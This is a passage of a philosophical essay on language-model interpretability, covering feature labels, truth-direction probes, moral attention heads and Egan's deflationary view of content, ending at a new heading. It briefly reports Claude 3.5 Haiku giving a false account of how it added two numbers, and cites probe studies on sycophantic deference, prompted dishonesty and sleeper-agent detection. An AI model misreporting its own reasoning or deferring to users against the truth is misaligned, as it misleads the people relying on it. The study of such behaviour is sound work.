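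One early feature, for the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. A late feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying the "hair" feature by the right amount produced fluent sentences that mentioned hair. Amplifying the "primary" feature strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". So the "primary" feature has a causal role that the output score doesn't capture. It leads later layers to respond as they would to the word itself, including by predicting "school".

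A label based on the texts that activate a feature is at most a claim about what the feature tracks, while a label based on the feature's effects describes part of its role. When a researcher says that a feature "represents war", it matters which was measured, because the two can differ for the same feature, as the business feature shows. Conceptual role semantics can allow for this difference, since a role includes both what leads to a state and what follows from it.

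Some features have effects that no single word describes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the model's predictions changed. In one task, the prompt states that every storpist is a stopin (both made-up words), and the model must complete "Every storpist is a" with "stopin". A feature that helps the model apply such a rule will promote "stopin" here and some other word when the rule is different. Features associated with tasks like this mostly had scattered effects. Features associated with identifying a city's country had more orderly effects, but even these rarely pushed the predictions in one consistent direction.

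Part of this contrast may arise because the researchers chose the two groups of features by different methods. Still, if a feature's function is to apply rules, its effects should vary, and its role would be closer to that of "if" than to that of "Paris". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the related point that a feature can affect which other parts of the text the model attends to, or how much attention a position receives, without corresponding to any recognisable word.

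### Commitments and entitlements

All of these roles are causal, since they concern what activates a feature and what happens when it is active. Brandom's theory of meaning also starts from inference, but the roles it describes are normative. In lecture slides from 2025, *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom takes the content of a declarative sentence to consist in its role as a premise and a conclusion. That role depends on what follows from the sentence, whether or not anyone draws the conclusion.

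On Brandom's account, to assert something is to change what one is committed and entitled to, and speakers keep track of these changes in themselves and each other. Suppose Ana tells Ben, "The bakery is shut on Mondays." She is now committed to that claim, and also to the claim that the bakery will be shut next Monday, even if she never thinks about next Monday. She is entitled to her commitment if she has a good enough reason, such as having seen the sign on the door. She is not entitled to add that she bought bread there last Monday while it was open, unless she withdraws or qualifies what she said. Ben may now repeat the claim, and if people ask how he knows, he can refer them to Ana.

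If Ana absent-mindedly walks to the bakery the following Monday, her claim has failed to have one of its expected effects. This failure affects the claim's causal role in her thinking but leaves its normative role intact. She was still committed to the bakery being shut, and Ben can reasonably ask what she is doing there.

Price's definition of inferential role admits causal and computational links, so the Texas features qualify. On Brandom's account those links aren't enough, because inferential role depends on commitments and entitlements. A feature can't undertake a commitment, and it isn't something anyone could be entitled to. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* finds structural similarities between transformers and Brandom's semantics, but such similarities concern how the network works causally.

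Lindsey and colleagues report a case in which the two kinds of role differ. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another determines that it ends in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Combining them gives 95. Asked how it got this answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This reply is a false account of how the model computed the sum, which is what it was asked for, but a good justification for the answer. People often justify claims with reasons that played no part in how they reached them, and in the game of giving reasons this can be enough to keep their entitlement to the claim.

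### Conforming to a rule and following one

Brandom rejects the idea that the normative role can be built out of the causal one by defining a correct move as the one a speaker or a system regularly makes. He calls this idea regularism and, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules, objects that regular behaviour fits many rules.

A version of Saul Kripke's addition example works for networks. Suppose a network has answered every sum of two numbers below 100 correctly and has never been given a larger number. Its behaviour fits both the rule "add the numbers" and the rule "add the numbers if both are below 100, and otherwise answer 5". If it now answers 5 to 100 + 100, that answer is wrong under the first rule but right under the second.

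Interpretability research can help determine which rule a network follows, because researchers can examine its mechanism as well as its past answers, but it may not settle the question. If nothing in the network treats numbers of 100 and above differently, that counts against the second rule. But if a researcher finds a mechanism that produces 5 in those cases, we can say either that the network adds and has a fault or that it follows the second rule correctly, and both descriptions fit the findings. The fuel gauge with the stuck float, the frog and the bee raised the same problem.

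Brandom also rejects the opposite idea, which he calls regulism, that following a rule means consulting a statement of it. Applying the statement would require another rule, and so on without end. He thinks the norms are instead implicit in a practice in which people treat each other's moves as correct or incorrect.

Appealing to the ways people correct each other may not escape the difficulty, since those are also regularities that fit many rules. Brandom responds that one can't fully describe the practice without normative words. This is consistent, but it leaves him with no reduction of norms to replace the regularist's. His argument shows that mechanism alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake, but not that only human practices can.

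Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, applies Brandom's argument to language models. Sambrotta argues that the models' outputs conform to patterns of good inference, but that the models don't follow the rules of inference because they don't respond to them as norms. The outputs therefore only simulate assertion. Sambrotta calls them "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but lack a speaker who takes on the commitments.

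### Training, correction and participation

Post-training rewards some answers and not others, which could be seen as correcting the model. Sambrotta responds that this teaches the model only statistical norms about which words go together, whereas adults who correct a child treat the child as having made a claim and having to answer for it.

The first part of this answer is weak, because when a program rewards a model for code that runs correctly, the reward depends on what the code does, and describing how the model learns doesn't settle what it has learned. The second part is stronger. Training might give a feature the function of tracking something, and so a standard by which it can go wrong, but a fuel gauge also has such a standard without asserting anything.

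Models also respond to correction in conversation. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes a user who asks what Paris is known for, is told about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and replies that they meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the right town. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, the ability to adjust to norms through learned patterns. It falls short of norm-responsibility, which requires recognising that one is bound by the norms and treating one's claims as commitments. For example, a model may accept that Australia's capital is Canberra and then say "Sydney" again when the conversation is reset.

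Resetting the conversation proves less than Leighton suggests, because a commitment can outlast the speaker's memory of making it. If Ana forgets what she said about the bakery, she is still committed to it, since Ben can remind her and hold her to it. In the model's case, there seems to be no lasting speaker that others can hold to a claim and that must then defend it or give it up.

Leighton doubts that long-term memory could supply the missing capacity, because retrieving an earlier claim isn't the same as owning it. The system would have to identify the claim as its own, let it constrain what it says later, and reconcile any conflict by defending, revising or retracting it. Researchers could test for much of this in behaviour. Yet Leighton also requires self-awareness, and says both that the argument concerns only current kinds of system and that better training will not close the gap.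 These claims are hard to combine. Better systems might acquire the missing capacity if it consists of keeping and reconciling commitments. If it is a kind of self-consciousness, Leighton needs to explain why keeping track of commitments in practice would not be enough.

Leighton nevertheless thinks that models already participate in linguistic practice. People draw conclusions from their outputs, challenge them and rely on them, and this gives the outputs content, much as use gives content to a map. Applying Price's distinction, Leighton says that the outputs have inferential roles, but that it is disputed whether they represent the world in the stronger sense. On this account, the outputs can function as claims even though the commitments belong to the people who build, deploy or use the system.

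Sambrotta denies that this makes the outputs assertions by proxy, because in typical conversations the model doesn't speak on behalf of any identifiable person or body. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant. It is less convincing when a shop's chatbot tells a customer that returns are free, since the customer can reasonably hold the shop to it. Sambrotta also rejects the suggestion that models make early, partial assertions, as young children might, arguing that models have no grasp of inferential norms at all. Leighton's examples of correction are at least some evidence against this.

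Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a text has meaning just because readers take it to have one. If an ant crawling across the sand leaves a trail shaped like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by may read it as a sentence, but the trail has no meaning. They think the same is true of models' outputs, because only a speaker's intentions could settle whether "bat" meant the animal or the sports equipment, and models have no such intentions.

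Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case rests partly on how models work, and the experiments bear on that part. They argue that a model has no memories about places to consult when someone asks for directions, only information about which tokens tend to occur together. But Claude 3.5 Haiku has stored a connection between Dallas and Texas and uses it to reach an answer, which changes when researchers replace the middle step. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that such a connection is not a belief and cannot supply an intention, but that is a claim about what beliefs and intentions require. The comparison with the ant now gives that claim little support, because nothing in the ant connects one place with another.

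Even if the outputs have meaning, it doesn't follow that anyone has asserted them. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau notes that a model's words might refer successfully while its statements remain false or unstable, and therefore focuses on commitment and accountability instead of reference. A user who learns that "Austin" refers to Austin, and that the model reached this answer through the intermediate step "Texas", still doesn't know who is accountable for the claim if it is wrong.

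## How models represent truth in factual, logical and moral statements

People call "Paris is in France", "99 is less than 100" and "cruelty is wrong" true without seeming to change the sense of the word. Deflationists accept this, since they think "true" has the same minimal function whatever the subject. Local expressivists also let people call moral claims true, but they expect an underlying divide between claims that represent the world and claims that express attitudes. Truth is the best available test case for this divide because a feature for truth could cover everything that people assert, while a feature for red or for capital cities concerns only one subject. Researchers can therefore check whether a truth feature covers moral claims along with the rest.

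### Finding a truth direction

The simplest way to find a truth direction is the method MacDiarmid's team used for sleeper agents. Researchers subtract the model's average activity for false statements from its average for true ones, then measure how far a new statement's activity lies along the resulting direction. But the direction also captures any other average difference between the two sets.

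In the invented example below, the activity has two dimensions. The first is positive if the model's training text often mentions the two places together, and the second is positive if the statement is true. If we use only the first two statements, the probe's direction is [2, 1] − [−2, −1] = [4, 2]. If we use all four, the association cancels out and the direction is [0, 2]. A positive score means the probe classifies the statement as true.

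| Statement | Association | Truth | Score using two statements | Score using all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −2 | −1 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | −2 | 1 | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | 2 | −1 | 6 | −2 |

The first probe gets both negated statements wrong, even though the activity contains a perfectly good number for truth.

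Something like this seems to have happened in early work. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a kind of probe developed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They trained the probes on activity from Meta's LLaMA 30B, using statements about animals, cities, inventions and similar subjects. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of new true and false scientific statements, but only 37 to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Of six such probes tested on negated statements about science or companies, five did worse than chance. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53 to 60%.

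Later that year, Marks and Tegmark got much better results in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using simpler statements and Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They first used patching to find out where to look for a truth direction. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", replaced some of its activity with activity from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and checked whether the model became more likely to call the statement true. The activity that mattered was at the city's name, the end of the statement and the answer itself, and they looked for a truth direction at the end of the statement.

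Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better on new subjects when trained on statements together with their negations. In the two larger models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on statements comparing two numbers were more than 95% accurate at telling true from false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but the 70-billion-parameter model used a common direction. They suggest that larger models represent more general concepts.

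They also tested whether the models use these directions, by adding one to the activity for false statements and subtracting it for true ones. They measured the result as follows:

effect = change in the preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" ÷ original gap in that preference between true and false statements

Suppose a model's preference averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to +0.42. The effect is the increase divided by the original gap, or 1.02 ÷ 1.2 = 0.85. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 on false statements about Spanish words and 0.97 on true ones. A direction learned by logistic regression, a more common way to train a probe, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements with about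 the same accuracy.

A direction like this might mark likely text instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark could partly rule this out because a likely negated statement can be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model predicts "France". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some negated statements. The interventions are less conclusive because, for the Spanish words, true statements were nearly always the likely ones, and pushing false statements along the direction for likely text had an effect of 0.70.

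More recent work found both the good and the bad results in a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it got nearly all negated statements wrong, and it classified them well only from the middle layers on. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when the statement contains "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and after that the second explained more. A researcher who probed only an early layer would therefore have found something closer to association than to truth.

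### What a state has to do to count as a belief

Someone who accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" because both mention places that go together has not judged either to be true. Accepting a statement means rejecting its negation, and it should also affect how one judges statements that follow from it. An internal state that had neither effect would lack the inferential role of a judgement about truth, however well it matched a list of facts.

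In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should do the same for the two joined by "and", and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup".
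- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing text. If researchers push the activity for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, for example, the model should give worse advice about which of two record players is cheaper.

A state that marks what most people believe could be both accurate and coherent on uncontroversial facts, so meeting these two criteria is not enough to show that a state tracks truth. Uniformity is the criterion that matters most for the dispute about moral claims. Unlike the other criteria, Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely because a uniform state is useful to researchers, and they allow that a model might track truth piecemeal. Finding different directions for moral and factual claims would therefore not by itself show that the model lacks a notion of truth for one of them.

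### What premises do to a truth direction

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied how truth directions respond to premises. One of their prompts contains the question of whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. They compared a probe's output for the answer with and without the preceding premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter.

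In Llama-2-7B, one probe trained without premises gave the answers an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared alone. Relevant premises raised this to 0.78 for answers they support and lowered it to 0.24 for answers they contradict. So a direction learned from questions and answers alone also reflects what the preceding sentences imply.

But the probe also responded to text it should have ignored. Replacing the premises with random characters changed its output, in either direction, by about as much as the real premises did. Unrelated premises had nearly as large an effect. A probe trained on prompts with relevant premises did better, but irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of the real premises.

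The researchers also told the model that the premises were incorrect. A model could reasonably accept this and stop treating the premises as support for the answer, or it could rely on its stored information that New York is in the northern hemisphere. The probe trained without premises gave supported answers an average score of 0.59, between the results expected from these two responses. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version went further towards treating the premises as incorrect, as the prompt stated.

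In a final test, Schouten and colleagues pushed the activity for the premises towards falsehood in Llama-2-13B. The probability of answers that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers that contradicted them rose. This is direct evidence that the direction has a causal role in inference, because a premise's position along it partly determines the position of the conclusion. The premises were all about school science. Quasi-realists have to explain why moral claims can serve as premises, so a moral version of the experiment would be relevant to them. Researchers could push "lying is wrong" towards falsehood and see what happens to "getting your little brother to lie is wrong".

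### Five kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison so far. They collected about 1,200 true and false statements of each of four kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional (such as claims about Frodo and the Ring). For ethical truth, they used 4,000 short descriptions of actions from the ETHICS benchmark. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

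A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical statements. The transfer to ethics is impressive because the ethical items had a different form. In these, the user described an action and the assistant replied "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", whereas in the other four kinds the user asked for a fact and the assistant replied with the statement. Still, the labels for the actions record what people generally accept, so all the probes may have detected replies that most people would endorse.

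Results on two other datasets suggest that the probes had not simply found truth. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as deceptive. Probes trained on the five kinds scored only about 0.55 on these datasets. On the second, that score is too high for a probe for literal truth, which should score close to 0 because the labels are reversed, and too low for a probe for doing what the prompt asks, which should score close to 1.

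A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has directions for truth in general. But to do well on the reversed dataset, the probe must classify a true statement one way in an ordinary conversation and the opposite way when the prompt asks for dishonesty, so it can't be a probe for literal truth. It may be closer to a probe for whether a reply is the right one in the circumstances.

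After removing the general directions, the researchers found some directions that separated true from false for one kind of statement but were close to useless for the others, and some that several kinds shared. They estimate that directions shared by three to six of the datasets make up most of the relevant space. One of these is shared by ethical, definitional and logical statements. Definitional, empirical and fictional statements shared some directions even after the researchers had removed the more general ones. It would be odd for statements about Frodo to share directions with statements about boiling water if the important division were between claims that describe the world and claims that do not.

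The narrower directions may reflect differences in wording and format as well as differences between kinds of truth, especially for ethics. But they did have some effect on behaviour when Ying and colleagues tested Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Pushing activity along a narrow direction raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while pushing it along a general direction lowered the ratio by about 7%. The general direction might therefore be a combination of narrower ones that a probe can read but the model doesn't use as a unit. The questions were all factual, so the experiment doesn't show which directions guide a model's moral answers.

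Post-training also changes these relations. On the cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model deferred to the user, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds scored 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after it. If truth directions depend on what post-training rewards, a comparison between moral and factual claims might give different results for two versions of the same model.

### Truths that a model has to work out

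A model can simply recall most of these statements. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that it has to work out, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. They ran these tests on four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the figures here are again for Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82 on new five-city lists, but one trained on two-city lists, which the model can check without really counting, scored only 0.57 on them. The decline began with three-city lists. Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes trained on equations with one operation did well on similar equations but much worse on equations with two, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Yet the one-operation probe scored an average of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, so in this model simple equations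 have more in common with simple facts about cities than with harder equations.

These models may have a notion of truth for hard sums but not have worked out whether each sum is correct, just as a person who has only glanced at a long sum has no view about it. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions, and they read the activity straight after the statement, before the model could write out any steps. Difficulty could also distort comparisons between moral and factual claims. If a truth direction worked for "Paris is in France" and failed for a complicated moral dilemma, the cause might be the dilemma's difficulty rather than its moral content.

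The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When the researchers first asked "Is the following correct?", the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. After instructions like this, probes trained on two-operation sums also worked much better on facts about cities. Comparing kinds of statement is therefore fair only if the prompts match, and in the study of five kinds of truth, the ethical prompts differed from the others.

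### Are "moral" components moral?

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used much more closely matched prompts in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Researchers sometimes call a part of a model "moral" because changing it changes the answer to a moral question. Such a part might respond to moral content, to judgements by any standard, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

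The study covered 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each, the researchers had already found ten attention heads that strongly affect how the model completes sentences ending in "is morally". They wrote new pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In other pairs the standard is etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence, as when a guest greets or avoids the host of a party. A third group concerns how good a thing or situation is, such as a harvest after drought or after steady rain. Five annotators who did not know each pair's purpose checked them. Of the 227 pairs that passed, 80 were moral, 107 involved another standard and 40 concerned how good a thing or situation is.

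To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better one. They recorded how far this shifted the model's predictions towards words like "acceptable" and away from words like "wrong". They then calculated the ten heads' share of the total effect of all heads. The share for moral pairs, divided by the share for pairs with other standards, was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. So these heads were no more important for moral judgments than for judgments by other standards, such as manners.

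Removing the ten heads supported this. With "morally" in the prompt, removing them reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a median of 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the other standards. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

The heads are not specific to norms either. The researchers added pairs about good or bad events that involve nobody's conduct, such as a person winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads had the same share for these pairs as for pairs about etiquette and the other non-moral standards. A single direction could also shift every kind of judgement, including judgements about things. "Evaluative" therefore describes the heads and this direction better than "moral" or "normative".

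Many individual features that had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally". They were nearly as active when the prompt called a harvest morally good or bad as when it concerned a moral matter, and almost inactive without the word. The models do have information about which standard applies, since they favoured the annotators' standard in 81 to 92% of cases when they completed a phrase with "is a matter of". In seven of the eight smaller models, removing or replacing the direction for moral words weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11% and other preferences less or not at all. These models contain something specifically moral, but it contributes only a little to their moral verdicts.

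This study offers limited evidence about the dispute over truth because all of its pairs, even those about harvests, concern whether something is good or bad, and none concerns a descriptive claim such as "Paris is in France". It shows that moral judgements share mechanisms with other evaluations, which fits Gibbard and Blackburn's expressivism, since their view extends to norms and values beyond morality. But they distinguish evaluation from description, and the study doesn't test that distinction. Researchers could test it by removing the same ten heads while a model judges claims about geography, and by removing a truth direction while it judges cruelty.

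### Do the results separate the views?

A representationalist who thinks truth is a substantial relation might expect true statements of every kind to share a feature that the model relies on. Ying and colleagues found a shared direction in the model's activity, but pushing activity along it made factual answers slightly worse. This is weak evidence against the expectation, which a representationalist about human language need not hold.

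Deflationism is compatible with a model having no single truth direction. If calling a statement true adds nothing to it, a model could accept that Paris is in France and that cruelty is wrong through separate states that share no truth feature. Deflationists would have more trouble explaining a finding that moral statements follow different rules, for example that accepting one does not involve rejecting its negation, but none of these studies found that.

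Local expressivists who are quasi-realists also expect moral claims to look like factual ones, since that resemblance is what they set out to explain. If they are right, factual and moral claims should differ in what leads a model to accept them. For factual claims, that would be stored information about the subject, and for moral claims it would be something that functions like approval. The general and narrow directions fit this view, as does the evaluative machinery that Liga and colleagues found. But these findings also fit Price's view that all assertions share one function and that different kinds have further functions of their own. The local view would gain some support if the deepest division in the model were between evaluative claims and all others. Studies so far have found several different divisions, some of which depend on difficulty or format.

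The results therefore don't favour either kind of expressivism over the other. They count more clearly against the older view that moral sentences are neither true nor false, if that view implies that a competent speaker would treat moral sentences quite differently from statements of fact.

### Does the shared structure come from the text?

A sceptic may object that even this conclusion is too strong. People write "that's true" in reply to moral remarks, contradict each other about cruelty and argue from moral premises. A model lowers its training loss by predicting such text, and treating moral sentences like other declarative sentences helps it do so. Any shared direction would then reflect how people write assertions, and would not be evidence about whether moral claims correspond to any facts.

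This objection is mostly right about the shared directions, and one of Liga and colleagues' results also supports it. In one test, the models chose between two options labelled A and B, so that neither the prompt nor the answer contained an evaluative word. Removing the ten heads then had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models. In the other half, the heads may be closely tied to evaluative vocabulary.

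The same worry arises for factual claims, but researchers can test for it with facts that people often get wrong, such as Australia's capital. A matching test for morality would need true moral claims that most people reject. Choosing those claims means taking a side in ethics. Both studies took their labels from ordinary people's judgements.

Suppose researchers trained a model only on texts from a society that approved of slavery, and its truth direction marked "slavery is wrong" as false. We would say that the model was mistaken. Expressivists can agree, because they treat that judgment as a moral claim like any other. They could add that the direction followed the writers' attitudes, as they would have predicted. A realist who thinks that people can detect wrongness would reply that the writers failed to detect it and that the model learned their mistake.

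Someone who identifies wrongness with a natural property, such as a tendency to cause suffering, can test more, because researchers could vary how much suffering an action causes while keeping people's opinion of it the same. Liga and colleagues compared phrases about failing to fasten a child's seatbelt and failing to fasten one's own. The models' judgments were more severe for such harms to others than for the same harms to oneself in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less severe in none. But most people would presumably also judge the harms to others more severely, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the harm from the effect of people's opinion.

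## Whether the content of a feature is found or assigned by the researcher

Liga and colleagues' results suggest that "evaluative" is a better label than "moral" for some attention heads. This might be a discovery about what the heads represent, or only a more useful way of describing what they do. The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that claims about the content of internal states are always partly a matter of useful description. Like Price, she doubts that representation explains as much as people assume, though she is concerned with states inside a system and he is concerned with assertion.

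### The mechanism and the gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan separates a representation's vehicle, the physical state that has the causal effects, from its content, what the state represents. Her example is a device that adds. One mapping groups the device's physical states into numerals, which are the vehicles, and a second assigns numbers to the numerals. If the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5, and the same holds for other sums, the device adds. Egan is a realist about vehicles and compares them to genes, which biologists identify by their causal role in producing proteins.

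Egan's theory of a mechanism has three parts: the mathematical function it computes, the structures and steps by which it does so, and facts about its normal environment, including what its states reliably vary with. She argues that these are enough to explain why the system succeeds. She treats the further claim that a state represents an edge or a fly as a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability the theorist wanted to explain, such as seeing. A gloss also helps people follow what happens inside the system, and it can serve as a placeholder in the theory until researchers work out the details.

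One of Egan's reasons for keeping everyday content out of the theory is that the same mechanism could have had a different content. *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses a model of reaching in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. Suppose the hand is 3 centimetres to the right of some fixed point and 1 above it, and a cup is 5 to the right and 4 above. The hand must move 2 to the right and 3 up. A mariner 3 miles east and 1 mile north of port, looking for treasure 5 miles east and 4 miles north of it, does the same subtraction and so computes the same function. In that case the numbers represent positions at sea instead of the positions of a hand and a cup.

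Her other reason is that the facts are usually compatible with several contents. A theorist who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that its state represents flies, and one who studies how its eyes work may say small, dark, moving things. Egan thinks both are right to choose the content that suits their purpose. Once a theorist has chosen "fly", the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. In her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan accepts the consequence that states are accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss.

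### What researchers measured about the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Egan allows that patterns of activity in an artificial network can be vehicles. A famous candidate comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who studied Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions:

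activity ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training penalises errors in the sum and high strengths, and the second penalty keeps most strengths at zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The researchers did not give it a list of concepts to find. They labelled directions after training by looking at what activated them, and for one direction the strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

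They then tested the label by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that the label fits cleanly. Strong activations scored high. Weak ones scored lower, and some of them came from text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The researchers also gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and this feature was the most active on average in each. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activity from text. When they held the feature at ten times its maximum strength, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

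Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature is active when a text is about the bridge, because such texts are hard to collect without bias.

For Egan, all of these findings belong to the theory because they concern what the direction varies with and what it causes. The label adds a short summary that lets a reader guess most of them, including the response to Greek text and the effect of increasing the feature's activation. It also adds a standard for what counts as an error, which the measurements do not provide.

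### Other labels for the same measurements

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 post, objects that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the feature's strongest activations. The researchers themselves rated text at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates from a graph that the label fits less than 10% of activations, and compares using it to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by noting that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. A reader of the post suggested weighting each activation by its strength.

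How well a label fits a feature can depend heavily on whether activations are weighted by strength. Suppose 60 of a feature's 1,000 activations have a strength of 10 and concern the bridge, while the other 940 have a strength of 0.2 and do not. The label fits only 6% of the activations, but those make up 76% of the total strength (600 of 788). The 6% figure matters to someone who wants an alarm that goes off only when the bridge comes up, and the 76% figure to someone who wants to know what the feature mostly contributes to the model's output. Neither figure is correct independently of such a purpose, which is the kind of case Egan has in mind.

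Several labels fit the published measurements about equally well, but they disagree about whether the feature makes a mistake when it is weakly active on a text about another San Francisco landmark:

| Label | Is this weak activity a mistake? |
|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Yes |
| San Francisco landmarks, above all the bridge | No |
| How likely it is that the text concerns the bridge | No, if the likelihood really is low |
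| A push towards talking about the bridge | Only if talking about the bridge would be out of place |

Templeton and colleagues suggest something like the third label when they say the strength might reflect the model's confidence. They also mention that the autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, or that directions that are not quite perpendicular may interfere. In either case, some of the weak activity is noise and can't be used to determine the content.

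Anthropic's own descriptions of its Golden Gate Bridge feature also vary. *Golden Gate Claude* calls it the concept of the bridge, while another announcement calls it a feature sensitive to mentions of the bridge, which are pieces of text rather than the bridge itself. Experiments could rule out some labels, for example by comparing the feature's responses to texts about San Francisco's other landmarks with its responses to texts about similar bridges elsewhere. But it would be very hard to tell whether the feature represents the bridge itself or mentions and pictures of it, because the model encounters the bridge only through them.

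### What realists say content explains

Realists about content reply that Egan moves too quickly from the claim that content is indeterminate to the claim that it depends on our interests. Orlandi (2026) argues in the review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that a toad's neurons may represent something even if we cannot say exactly what, and that some attributions are plainly better than others. For example, "tax law" would be a bad label for the bridge feature whatever the purpose of the research.

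Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had different content. Perhaps a state in the visual system and a state in the auditory system are different kinds of state because they represent different things, even if both result from the same calculation.

Realists also argue that describing a system in terms of content works so well because the system really has states with content and succeeds when those states are accurate. Suppose a tourist describes the bridge without naming it, and the model correctly says which city it is in. A realist would say that the model succeeded because it represented the right bridge. If the tourist had described a different bridge and the same feature had led the model to say "San Francisco", the realist would explain the failure as a misrepresentation. Egan would explain both answers by what activated the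 feature and what the feature caused. Her explanation predicts the same answers, but it does not by itself imply that the second is a mistake.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) uses Egan's own criteria to argue against her. For Egan, content must help determine a state's identity, and a natural relation, not the theorist's purpose, must fix that content. Heemskerk argues that content meets both requirements in Chang and Tsao's study of face recognition, because a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it, and because the content depends on what the system itself can distinguish and decode.

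One could apply this idea to the bridge feature by examining how later layers use its weak activity. If weak activity made the model more likely to mention San Francisco but no more likely to mention a bridge, this would favour the label about landmarks, whatever the researcher wanted to explain. Egan could accept the result as one more causal fact. The two sides can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the facts determine a single content. Realists argue convincingly that the facts exclude most labels, but they have not shown that only one is left. A function that the feature acquired in training would exclude more labels, but might still leave more than one.

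### Do researchers need content to find the vehicles?

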